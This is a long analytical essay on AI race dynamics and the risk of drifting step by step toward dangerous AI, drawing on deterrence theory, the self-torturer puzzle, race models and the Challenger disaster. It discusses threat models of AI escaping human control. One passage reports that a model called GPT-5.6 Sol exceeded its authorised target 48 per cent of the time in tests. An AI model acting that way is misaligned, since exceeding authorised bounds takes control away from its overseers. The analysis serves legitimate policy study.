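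| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to accept extreme risks |

One remedy is to draw the line earlier, at models that could automate research, before anyone puts them to work. That line would also restrict work on ordinary programming, because AI abilities tend to improve together, and a company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable with further training or better tools, so a rival that judged the model harmless when it was finished might be wrong three months later.

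Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can tolerate its enemy owning nuclear weapons because the act it has promised to punish, a launch, is unmistakable. AI has no equivalent of a launch, which they call the salami-slicing problem. They add in a footnote that for countries outside the recognised nuclear powers, the line is building a weapon, which they think is also clear and visible. Iran's record suggests that this line is less clear than they think. Its rivals argued for two decades about which activities short of a bomb were intolerable, even though inspectors could weigh the uranium.

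In a RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr expect each side to study the other's progress with something close to paranoia, because no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as Mazarr later quoted the critique. So the lack of a threshold could lead a state to attack too early as well as too late.

The argument that a rival would act too late is strongest when nobody knows where the danger point is. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be any of the next 40 steps. The rival would lose 100 units if it were reached, and can give up 5 units to block one step by sabotage. The first step has a one-in-40 chance of reaching the danger point, an expected loss of 2.5 units, so the rival lets it pass. As steps go by safely, fewer remain and the next one becomes riskier. The expected loss doesn't reach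 5 units until the 21st step, when the chance is one in 20. The rival would therefore let the first 20 steps pass, even though at the start there was an even chance that one of them was the danger point.

This rival judges the odds correctly and waits because each attack blocks only one step. If a single attack could end the whole series for 5 units, the rival should attack at once.

A lot depends on how well sabotage works, and MIRI expects it only to cause delay. Developers monitor their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied, has many operators, and can be switched off when an attack begins. The essay's author also took part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and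 China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed progress but did not stop it in any exercise he had seen.

### What a rival can see

Even a well-chosen line is no use to a state that can't tell when its rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold examined this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites can't photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

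Arnold describes three further problems. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can recognise it. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying that is supposed to reassure each side can also be used to steal the other's methods, which makes both sides more secretive. A state that fears sabotage even has a reason to publish false information that understates its progress.

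China can probably monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because American laboratories have been lax about security and the Chinese government can watch its own companies and citizens much more closely. The United States has one advantage, since leading Chinese companies often release models that anyone can download and examine. In both countries, though, the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement are unreleased ones that developers use internally.

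A state with poor information might miss a real breakthrough or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Arnold gives the example of an American government that sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and concludes that China is racing ahead.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) describes a false alarm from the spring of 2026. An American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The report had nothing to do with China's AI projects, but the incident shows how little evidence a government may need before it gets ready to act, even about a ship, which is much easier to inspect than a training run.

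Governments can learn about each other's AI programs through talks. Former American officials argued in July 2026 that talks on AI safety would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But a government is unlikely to reveal what its rival most wants to know.

MIRI points out that MAIM's proponents give a circular answer to this problem. They say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through those inspections. To get the inspections, it might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

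### Fully automated research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make two replies to the claim that MAIM has no red lines. The first is that it has one, the recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. If this is happening in a rival state, they say, disruption is clearly justified. Critics worry that a recursion could be over before anyone responded, but in most forecasts that Hendrycks and Khoja know of, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

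Their second reply is that deterrence doesn't need exact lines announced in advance. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, but no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Courts also enforce laws that rely on vague words like "reasonable". Governments can make a vague line clearer through continuing talks, and if the talks fail, a state can use a first act of sabotage to show its rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some threats are still too vague to influence anyone, such as a threat to respond to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

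Automated research is a better red line than most, but it still has, to different degrees, all four weaknesses that Altman identified.

Full automation of research is the least arbitrary of the proposed lines. A score of 80 per cent on a test is much like a score of 79, but removing the last human from research removes a bottleneck. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast. At 99 per cent it would go 100 times as fast, and at 100 per cent, human speed would no longer limit it, although experiments would still take time and computing power.

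The same arithmetic shows that the line does not cover every danger, since a company that stopped at 99 per cent would get an enormous speedup without crossing it. A state might also gain a dangerous advantage from AI that was exceptionally good at cyberattacks but did no research, or it might reach superintelligence more slowly with human researchers still in charge.

The line is *imprecise* too, because "fully autonomous" could mean several things. A laboratory might have a few people approve each experiment, even if they approve nearly all within seconds. Its government could then truthfully say that humans were directing the work.

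*Verification* looks hardest. A data centre running automated research may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks thinks a recursion would be discernible, and it might be if the rival had spies inside the laboratory. But even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate only very roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a better estimate without any cooperation.

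Their defence of ambiguity is stronger. Delaney supports it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* with the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what a jet must do before NATO shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Ambiguity can therefore make a state take fewer or smaller steps. Whether it can make a state stop is less clear, since the child on Schelling's riverbank kept going with only a vague idea of where the limit was.

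The comparison with cyberattacks also has a weakness. The American threat is vague about how much damage is too much, but damage such as a blackout would be plain to see. In a recursion, the activity would be hidden and the damage would come later, perhaps when it was too late to respond. Wildeford and Delaney also cite the American nuclear threat, but as an argument against MAIM, since China would have to consider that a cyberattack on an American AI project might bring nuclear retaliation.

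Hendrycks and Khoja have a more modest defence that survives most of these objections. Even if MAIM didn't stop a determined state, it could make the riskiest methods less attractive by attaching a threat to them. The state would also have to spend money and time protecting its data centres. If it did so while refusing inspections and ignoring warnings, its rivals would learn a good deal about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja add that many complaints about MAIM are complaints about the race itself, since poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rival states even if no one had proposed MAIM.

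### Would China have time to notice?

In his essay, Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers the case in which the United States leads and China must decide whether to act. He thinks steady progress would help China. If AI took months or years to move from automated research to superintelligence, China could follow the trend and respond before it was too late. A sudden jump might catch China unprepared, but he would be surprised to see one when progress has been so steady.

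If progress is too fast, China doesn't have time to act, and if it is too slow, China may not need to, because it can keep up by copying or stealing the leader's models. The argument applies between those extremes.

Delaney also doubts that watching the trend would be enough. Many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Even if Chinese spies described American laboratories accurately, their government could still misjudge how the technology would affect the balance of power. The United States could also make the trend easier to ignore by gradually increasing its computing power and the size of its training runs, so that no single increase gave China a reason to intervene.

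He puts rough probabilities on three claims, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

These multiply to about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and small adjustments change the result a lot. At 80 per cent each, the result would be 51 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it would be 12.5. The second figure means that Delaney thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China would not mount a serious response even if it expected to be powerless. His reasons include fear of escalation and that governments don't currently regard attacks on civilian AI projects as acceptable.

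A state can have time to notice a trend without having a reason to act on any particular day. The defender in Fearon's model foresees every slice and still prefers to concede each one. China might likewise watch American AI improve for years, understand exactly where it was going, and find at each step that a missile strike was worse than waiting.

### Why Mazarr finds gradual progress reassuring

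Mazarr helped write the RAND critique that found no obvious moment to strike. He is more hopeful in his 2026 essay, because with "a thousand incremental steps" neither side would face a single moment when it must attack or submit.

His argument relies on uneven progress as well as the number of steps. He expects that a country might lead in software while gaining little in biology or strategic planning, where causes are hard to separate and chance plays a large part. He also expects delays between an AI's discovery and any real advantage, because people still have to validate scientific results and factories have to make products. He thinks developers will also need new technical approaches, which would spread progress across more routes. A rival would therefore have time to catch up in one area while it fell behind in another.

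Mazarr finds some support for his view in how the American and Chinese governments behave. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking suggest that experts there see a long competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Neither side seems to expect a decisive moment soon. Mazarr concedes that this could change, and that a state that expected a sudden leap might attack even if none was coming, because leaders act on what they believe.

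Mazarr and MIRI agree that the next step will probably be too small and ambiguous to justify an attack, but they disagree about the combined effect of all the steps. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers that countries can prepare for, and doubts that the steps together will let any country dominate the others. MIRI thinks the steps lead to systems that may escape control or give their owner an overwhelming advantage. If MIRI is right, nobody would stop the process in time, because no single step would clearly justify an attack.

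Peace along the way would not settle the question, since Fearon's defender avoids war and still ends up with nothing.

Much of the disagreement about dominance depends on whether gradual progress stays at today's pace. If AI ability keeps doubling yearly, as in the earlier example, a six-month lead gives little advantage and Mazarr's case is strong. If the doubling time falls to a month, every step is still only a doubling, but a country six months behind has six doublings to make up. The delays in testing and manufacturing that Mazarr describes would reduce this advantage, though least in cyberwarfare, where a discovery can be used without manufacturing anything. The danger of losing control doesn't depend on a lead, because two countries could stay level and still both build systems that they couldn't control.

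### Summits, models and games

No crisis has tested this, so the evidence comes from what governments say and how people behave in exercises. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Chinese statement said that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to reduce the risk of accidental conflict.

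Public statements from both countries were closer to Mazarr's approach than to MAIM. China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together and avoid an arms race, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

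The two governments have not picked superintelligence as their threshold, despite the dialogue's name. The Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and China's foreign ministry has said that it respects the American wording (*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). Because the term covers every chatbot, it can't mark the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

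Formal models give a more pessimistic picture than the diplomats do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Suppose each country gets 3 units if neither sabotages the other's AI and 2 if both do. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is standard.) Whatever the other does, each country does better by committing sabotage, so both do and each gets 2 instead of 3. Root finds that wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. So in his model, the accumulated total, which Mazarr and MIRI disagree about, could give rivals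 a reason to restrain themselves.

Exercises with human players give some evidence that states would respond. In Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants played American officials responding to a possible AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who believed that the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures.

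Games of this kind probably exaggerate how often states would act. Players know the scenario is about a dangerous AI race, they have only an afternoon to do something interesting, and firing a missile in the game kills nobody. The finding about definitions is more useful, because real officials will also have to decide how to classify what they see before they decide how to respond.

### Maass's five conditions applied to AI

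Maass's model is a more systematic way to judge whether a rival would let the next step pass. In the model, a state has more reason to take small steps when retaliation would demand a lot of the rival and would be likely to fail, each step demands little of the state, the rival has little fear of further steps, and the state expects further gains.

**The risk of sabotage** to the state that carries it out depends on the method. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, so the condition clearly holds for physical attacks. Hacking is far less risky, and states already do it routinely. The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips, which Maass would count as retaliation because his model includes sanctions. The condition is therefore uncertain for milder responses, and states' behaviour over the past few years suggests that they will use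 the low-risk ones without waiting for a rival to cross a red line.

**The chance of reversal** is probably low, as the condition requires. An attack can destroy chips but not what researchers have learned, and a developer can keep copies of a finished model in several places. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Iran's nuclear sites were fewer and its defences weaker, yet the American and Israeli effort to destroy the sites had not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage and think that blocking chip supplies could delay a project for months or years. If so, an attack is much more likely to work before a model is finished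 than afterwards.

In the model, a rival retaliates when the sum of its present and feared losses exceeds the cost of retaliating divided by the chance that it works. Suppose that hacking costs 1 unit and works a tenth of the time, while a missile strike costs 50 units and works half the time. Hacking is then worthwhile once the total loss exceeds 10 units, and a strike once it exceeds 100. If the loss is between 10 and 100 units, the rival responds by hacking, which will probably fail. MIRI describes a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, where sabotage was common but progress continued.

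The next step toward superintelligence may cost a government nothing, so the condition on **the cost of a step** holds as long as investors and customers keep paying. A new frontier model can cost billions of dollars, while Madison's agent in Florida cost almost nothing. But developers expect to earn the money back from customers, and they would build most of these models even if no foreign rival existed.

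**Fear of what follows** is the most uncertain of the five and the most likely to change. Mazarr's reading of both governments suggests that it is still fairly low. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for that risk, but preparing for an accident is different from fearing conquest. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and a rival that believed him would have good reason to be afraid.

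**Expected further gains** are high, and this is the condition that holds most clearly. Each model can help to build the next, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. Rivals can read this too, and if they believe it, they will be more afraid of the next step for the same reason that the leader is eager to take it. In the example, once a rival fears more than 10 units of later losses, it has reason to hack the leader's laboratories in response to any step, however small, and above 100 units it has reason to consider missiles. The leader can then no longer protect itself by taking smaller steps.

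## Why would people who fear the danger point keep stepping toward it?

In Maass's model, the state taking small steps wants the series to continue, and only its rival fears where it leads. A state that seizes an islet may start a war, but the islet itself can't hurt it. With drift, the people taking the steps may themselves fear where they lead, because a developer that passes the danger point could lose control of its own system, and its staff would then be in as much danger as everyone else.

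Some developers and officials take these steps because they don't believe in the danger. Others say that AI could cause a catastrophe but keep building it. They may be insincere, but sincere people could also do this. Each step may look worth taking by itself, a rival may take it if they don't, or they may get used to each new level of risk.

### The man with the dial

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may try out as many settings as he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or move it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never move it down.

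Every week, moving up looks like free money. But at 1,000 he would be in so much constant pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to have the device off. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive. They form a circle, so he can't use them to rank the settings from best to worst. If he follows his preference every week, he ends up at a setting he finds unacceptable.

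He can feel the highest setting every week during his trials, so he doesn't lack information, but afterwards he still has the same reason to move up by one. Although he has no opponent, he is like the defender in Fearon's model, who foresees every slice and still concedes each one.

The puzzle has plenty of everyday versions. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes passing a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One more doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight or bank balance, however many he has already eaten.

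The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to environmental damage in 2006. She argued that a group could do such damage even without the conflict of interest usually blamed for pollution, in which each polluter gets the benefit and other people bear most of the harm. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dynamic Choice* (2007), gives the example of a community that wants to be healthy but also enjoys luxuries whose production causes cancer. Another month of production makes no significant difference to anyone's health, so the community always has a reason to allow one more.

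If Andreou is right, ending the race between AI developers would not be enough to prevent drift. A developer with no competitors could still train one more model, because the model would bring large benefits and seem to add almost no risk.

The comparison with AI is loose. Nobody can try out the later stages of AI for a week and then go back. The self-torturer can't reverse an increase in his setting, whereas a developer can withdraw some models, though not ones that people have already downloaded. His pain also increases gradually, but the danger from AI might begin suddenly.

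### Which step should he refuse?

Perhaps some of the man's weekly choices are mistakes. If 1,000 steps do him more than $10 million worth of harm, the average step does him more than $10,000 worth. At least one step must therefore harm him by more than he earns from it, even though he can't feel which one.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested a way for the self-torturer to detect a difference in pain between adjacent settings. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) describes and criticises their suggestion. During his trials, the man describes each setting many times without knowing which one it is. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next one up 96 per cent of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful". On Arntzenius and McCarthy's view, that small difference is evidence that the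 higher setting hurts more, and he should weigh the extra pain against the money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe it on other days. They also think the argument gives the wrong answer when a choice comes up only once. Suppose a man with mild chronic back pain can earn $100,000 by having a single injection that will worsen his back by an amount he can't feel. Nobody will offer him another. It seems perfectly reasonable for him to accept. But if he should refuse a step of that size when it comes in a series, then under the standard theory of rational choice he should refuse it here too, because the pain and the money are the same.

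Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a good book. The writer has to spend many afternoons on it, but no particular afternoon is necessary. Reading one more newspaper article instead of working will never be the reason the book doesn't get written, but a writer who always reads one more will never write it. They say that the writer's behaviour as a whole is irrational even though none of the individual choices is.

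The self-torturer also has a vague project, living a life fairly free of pain. In their view, this project permits him to turn down the money in a given week, even though taking it would be better looking at that week alone. It also requires him to use that permission at some point before the pain becomes unacceptable, though not at any particular setting.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson doubts that the puzzle calls for a new account of rational choice. The puzzle may be a case of the much older paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If it is, the problem is how people reason with vague words like "heap" or "unbearable".

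The more common advice is to choose a stopping point in advance, say setting 300, and stick to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be wrong with planning to stop at 25 and then stopping at 26, if 26 is acceptable and pays more. White objects instead that a man could make no plan, because he trusts himself to stop in time, and then go all the way to 1,000. He would clearly have gone wrong without breaking any plan. White therefore judges the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to make at the start, whether or not he made one.

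Keeping AI under human control is also a vague project, since there may never be a model that anyone could identify as one too many. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, a developer may stop at any sensible point, but the account doesn't identify one, so the developer can always put off stopping until the next model. They point out that people often manage vague projects without a plan, for example by quitting web surfing in time to finish a memo, though most people have had a lot of practice at that and nobody has had any at stopping AI development. White's test, which is whether a developer has gone past the limits it would have been reasonable to set years ago, seems more useful here because people can discuss it without knowing where the danger point is.

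### Half a per cent, 100 times

Each step toward dangerous AI may carry its own small risk, rather than adding to a growing harm like the pain from the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a version of the puzzle in which each cigarette has the same small chance of causing a dangerous mutation, however many the smoker has already had. The thousandth cigarette is no worse than the first, so the smoker can't point to a later one at which the risk starts to outweigh the pleasure.

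Suppose that each new frontier model has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. (The figure is invented, as nobody knows the real one.) The chance of getting safely through one model is 0.995. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* models is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the series is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Number of models | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
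|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

Developers have recently set a new record on Epoch AI's index every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 14 years.

A developer could know all this and still take every step. Suppose each model brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. If each model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected loss is 0.5 units, which is less than the benefit, and the calculation is the same for the hundredth model as for the first. If a catastrophe would do 300 units of harm, the expected loss is 1.5 units, and the developer shouldn't build even one model.

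Tenenbaum and Raffman find this all-or-nothing result implausible. Under the standard theory, it seems that someone with steady preferences should either always smoke or never smoke, but a sensible person might well smoke a few cigarettes and then quit to avoid the larger risk. A government that wanted several more years of better AI, but not a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe, would be in the same position.

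The standard theory gives a stopping point if the risk grows with each model. Suppose the first model carries a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe and each later one adds 0.1 percentage points, so that the sixth carries 1 per cent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, the sixth model's expected loss is 1 unit, which equals its benefit, and the developer should stop there. But to follow this rule, the developer would have to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

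### Does a safe record make the next step safer?

The 39 per cent figure depends on the risks being independent, and they might not be. In three hypothetical situations, each of 100 models, considered alone, has the same 0.5 per cent chance of being disastrous.

| Where the danger lies | Chance of disaster over 100 models | Risk of the 100th after 99 safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| All the models share a fatal flaw, or none does | 0.5% | 0% |
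| Each model brings a new, independent risk | 39% | 0.5% |
| One danger point lies somewhere in the next 200 models | 50% | 1.0% |

If the only danger is a flaw that every model would share, surviving the first model proves that the rest are safe. If each model's risk is independent, a safe record doesn't help predict whether the next model will be safe. But if there is a single hidden danger point, each safe step makes the next one riskier, as it did for the rival facing 40 steps in the previous section.

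AI probably involves a mixture of these. Successive models have similar designs and training, so they probably share many flaws, and years of ordinary use give some reassurance about those. But a new model can do things that earlier models couldn't. If AI has to reach a certain level of ability before it can escape human control, weaker models could behave well for years without showing whether the next one will.

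A safe record can be evidence of safety when the steps are alike. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe per model is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After 50 models without a catastrophe, the chance that the higher figure is correct falls from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent, and the estimated risk from the next model falls from 1.05 per cent to about 0.63 per cent. This is a modest improvement, and it assumes that the 51st model resembles the first 50. That assumption is hard to rely on because developers build new models to be more capable than the old ones.

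A hurried step may also make the next one more dangerous, even if it does no harm itself. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race leaves less time for work on keeping AI under control and draws money and people away from it. Racing also makes it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks.

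### Hurrying because a rival might

The self-torturer can stop without worrying that somebody else will turn his dial. Countries and companies developing AI don't have that comfort.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to master a powerful and dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy a version of the technology immediately. A more capable version gives it a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. In the model, *e* is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

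They may still take the risk. A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows why. In each round, two states choose whether to be careful or to hurry. Each state that hurries creates a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster costing both of them 1,000 units. If only one hurries, the other falls behind, which costs it 30 units. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of falling behind. These are the average results for one state, to the nearest unit:

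| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | −15 | −35 |
| State hurries | −5 | −25 |

Each state is 10 units better off if it hurries, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and each loses 25 units, when each would have lost only 15 if both had been careful. If they go on like this for 100 rounds, the chance of a disaster is 63 per cent. Each state considers a disaster more than 30 times as bad as falling behind, so neither is reckless in the ordinary sense. Each hurries because the extra risk it creates in any one round is just small enough to be worth taking.

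If the states were less hostile, and falling behind meant losing only 5 units, each would do better by being careful whatever the other did. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, greater enmity often makes a disaster more likely and never makes one less likely. They suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to take risks to catch up, but Russia might.

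Two states in a race can both end up worse off by hurrying, even if a disaster would harm only the state that caused it, because each still gains by beating the other. When a disaster would harm both, a state may also deploy early to end the race before a less careful rival causes one. Fear of the danger point can therefore push a developer toward it, if the developer thinks it would handle the technology more safely than its competitors. Companies have also cited competition when changing their safety policies.

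A race can be more dangerous when one side is somewhat behind than when the two sides are level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race in which competitors can cheat by cutting a corner. Two runners who are level may both run honestly, and one who is far behind may give up. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating. In their model, a state that is somewhat behind takes the greatest risks when enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of working.

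*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Their general willingness to take risks did not alone explain the results. The experiment suggests that ordinary people react to falling behind much as the theory predicts, though a laboratory game is very different from a national AI programme.

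In the model, making a technology somewhat safer can also increase the chance of a disaster, because states that would have waited decide that the risk is now acceptable. In one low-enmity example, where one state starts ahead of the other, both hold back from their most capable versions if deploying one carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy their most capable versions at every stage. Safety work that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would eventually bring the overall chance down again. When enmity is high, states may already be taking the risk, in which case making the technology safer helps.

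Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. If Mazarr is right that no country will gain a decisive advantage from a slightly better AI system, the pressure to hurry should be weaker than if MIRI is right.

Stafford and colleagues open their paper with a case from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. American leaders had wanted the bomb partly because they feared Germany was building one. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the project continued. The war with Japan was one reason it did, but the case suggests that a project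 started partly because of a rival may continue after that rival is gone.

### How damage became normal

People may also take a step because it no longer seems unusual. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and shuttle flights continued. When they found worse damage after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

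Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People in an organisation accept a departure from the original standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. She argued that managers mostly followed the rules and made decisions that looked reasonable to them, and she rejected the popular account in which they knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule.

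The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described an earlier flight on which gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only if the damage was three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong. Given the damage to the rings, NASA's record of successful flights should not have been reassuring.

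AI developers could make the same mistake with unwanted behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. After that, a rate of 40 per cent would have looked like an improvement, although most people would once have considered it alarming. But GPT-6 Astra's rate was zero, so developers do sometimes repair a fault instead of getting used to it.

### Experiments on gradual change

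In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested whether people accept misconduct more easily when it grows slowly. Participants had to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. The estimates became inflated little by little for some participants and all at once for others. In four experiments, participants were more likely to approve inflated estimates when the inflation was gradual, partly because they failed to notice it.

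This result needs independent support more than most. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues compared local temperatures with how often people commented on the weather, using more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People remarked less on unusual temperatures as they became used to them. Their idea of normal seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, so a change that continued for decades could keep looking small.

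But extreme temperatures continued to make people's posts more negative even after they had stopped talking about the weather, so they hadn't simply adapted. It would be worrying if people also stopped remarking on harms from AI that still affected them.

The way information is presented also matters. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a continuous measure of a warming trend, such as average winter temperature, and others a yes-or-no measure of the same trend, such as whether a lake froze each winter. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no data rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 0.54), a small to moderate effect. Follow-up experiments with another 398 people suggested that the yes-or-no data made a gradual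 trend look like a sudden shift.

Something similar could happen with AI. A two-point rise on an index of general ability is easy to ignore, but news that a model can now break into a web browser by itself might not be, even if both describe the same progress. However, none of these studies was about AI, and two were about the weather, which people don't deliberately change step by step. The studies show that people can lose track of gradual change, but not that AI developers have done so.

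Both teams of climate researchers refer to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. A real, healthy frog tries to get out when the water becomes uncomfortable. When the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz tried the experiment in 1869, only the frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in the water.

### Noticing and acting

The American public seems to have noticed what is happening with AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

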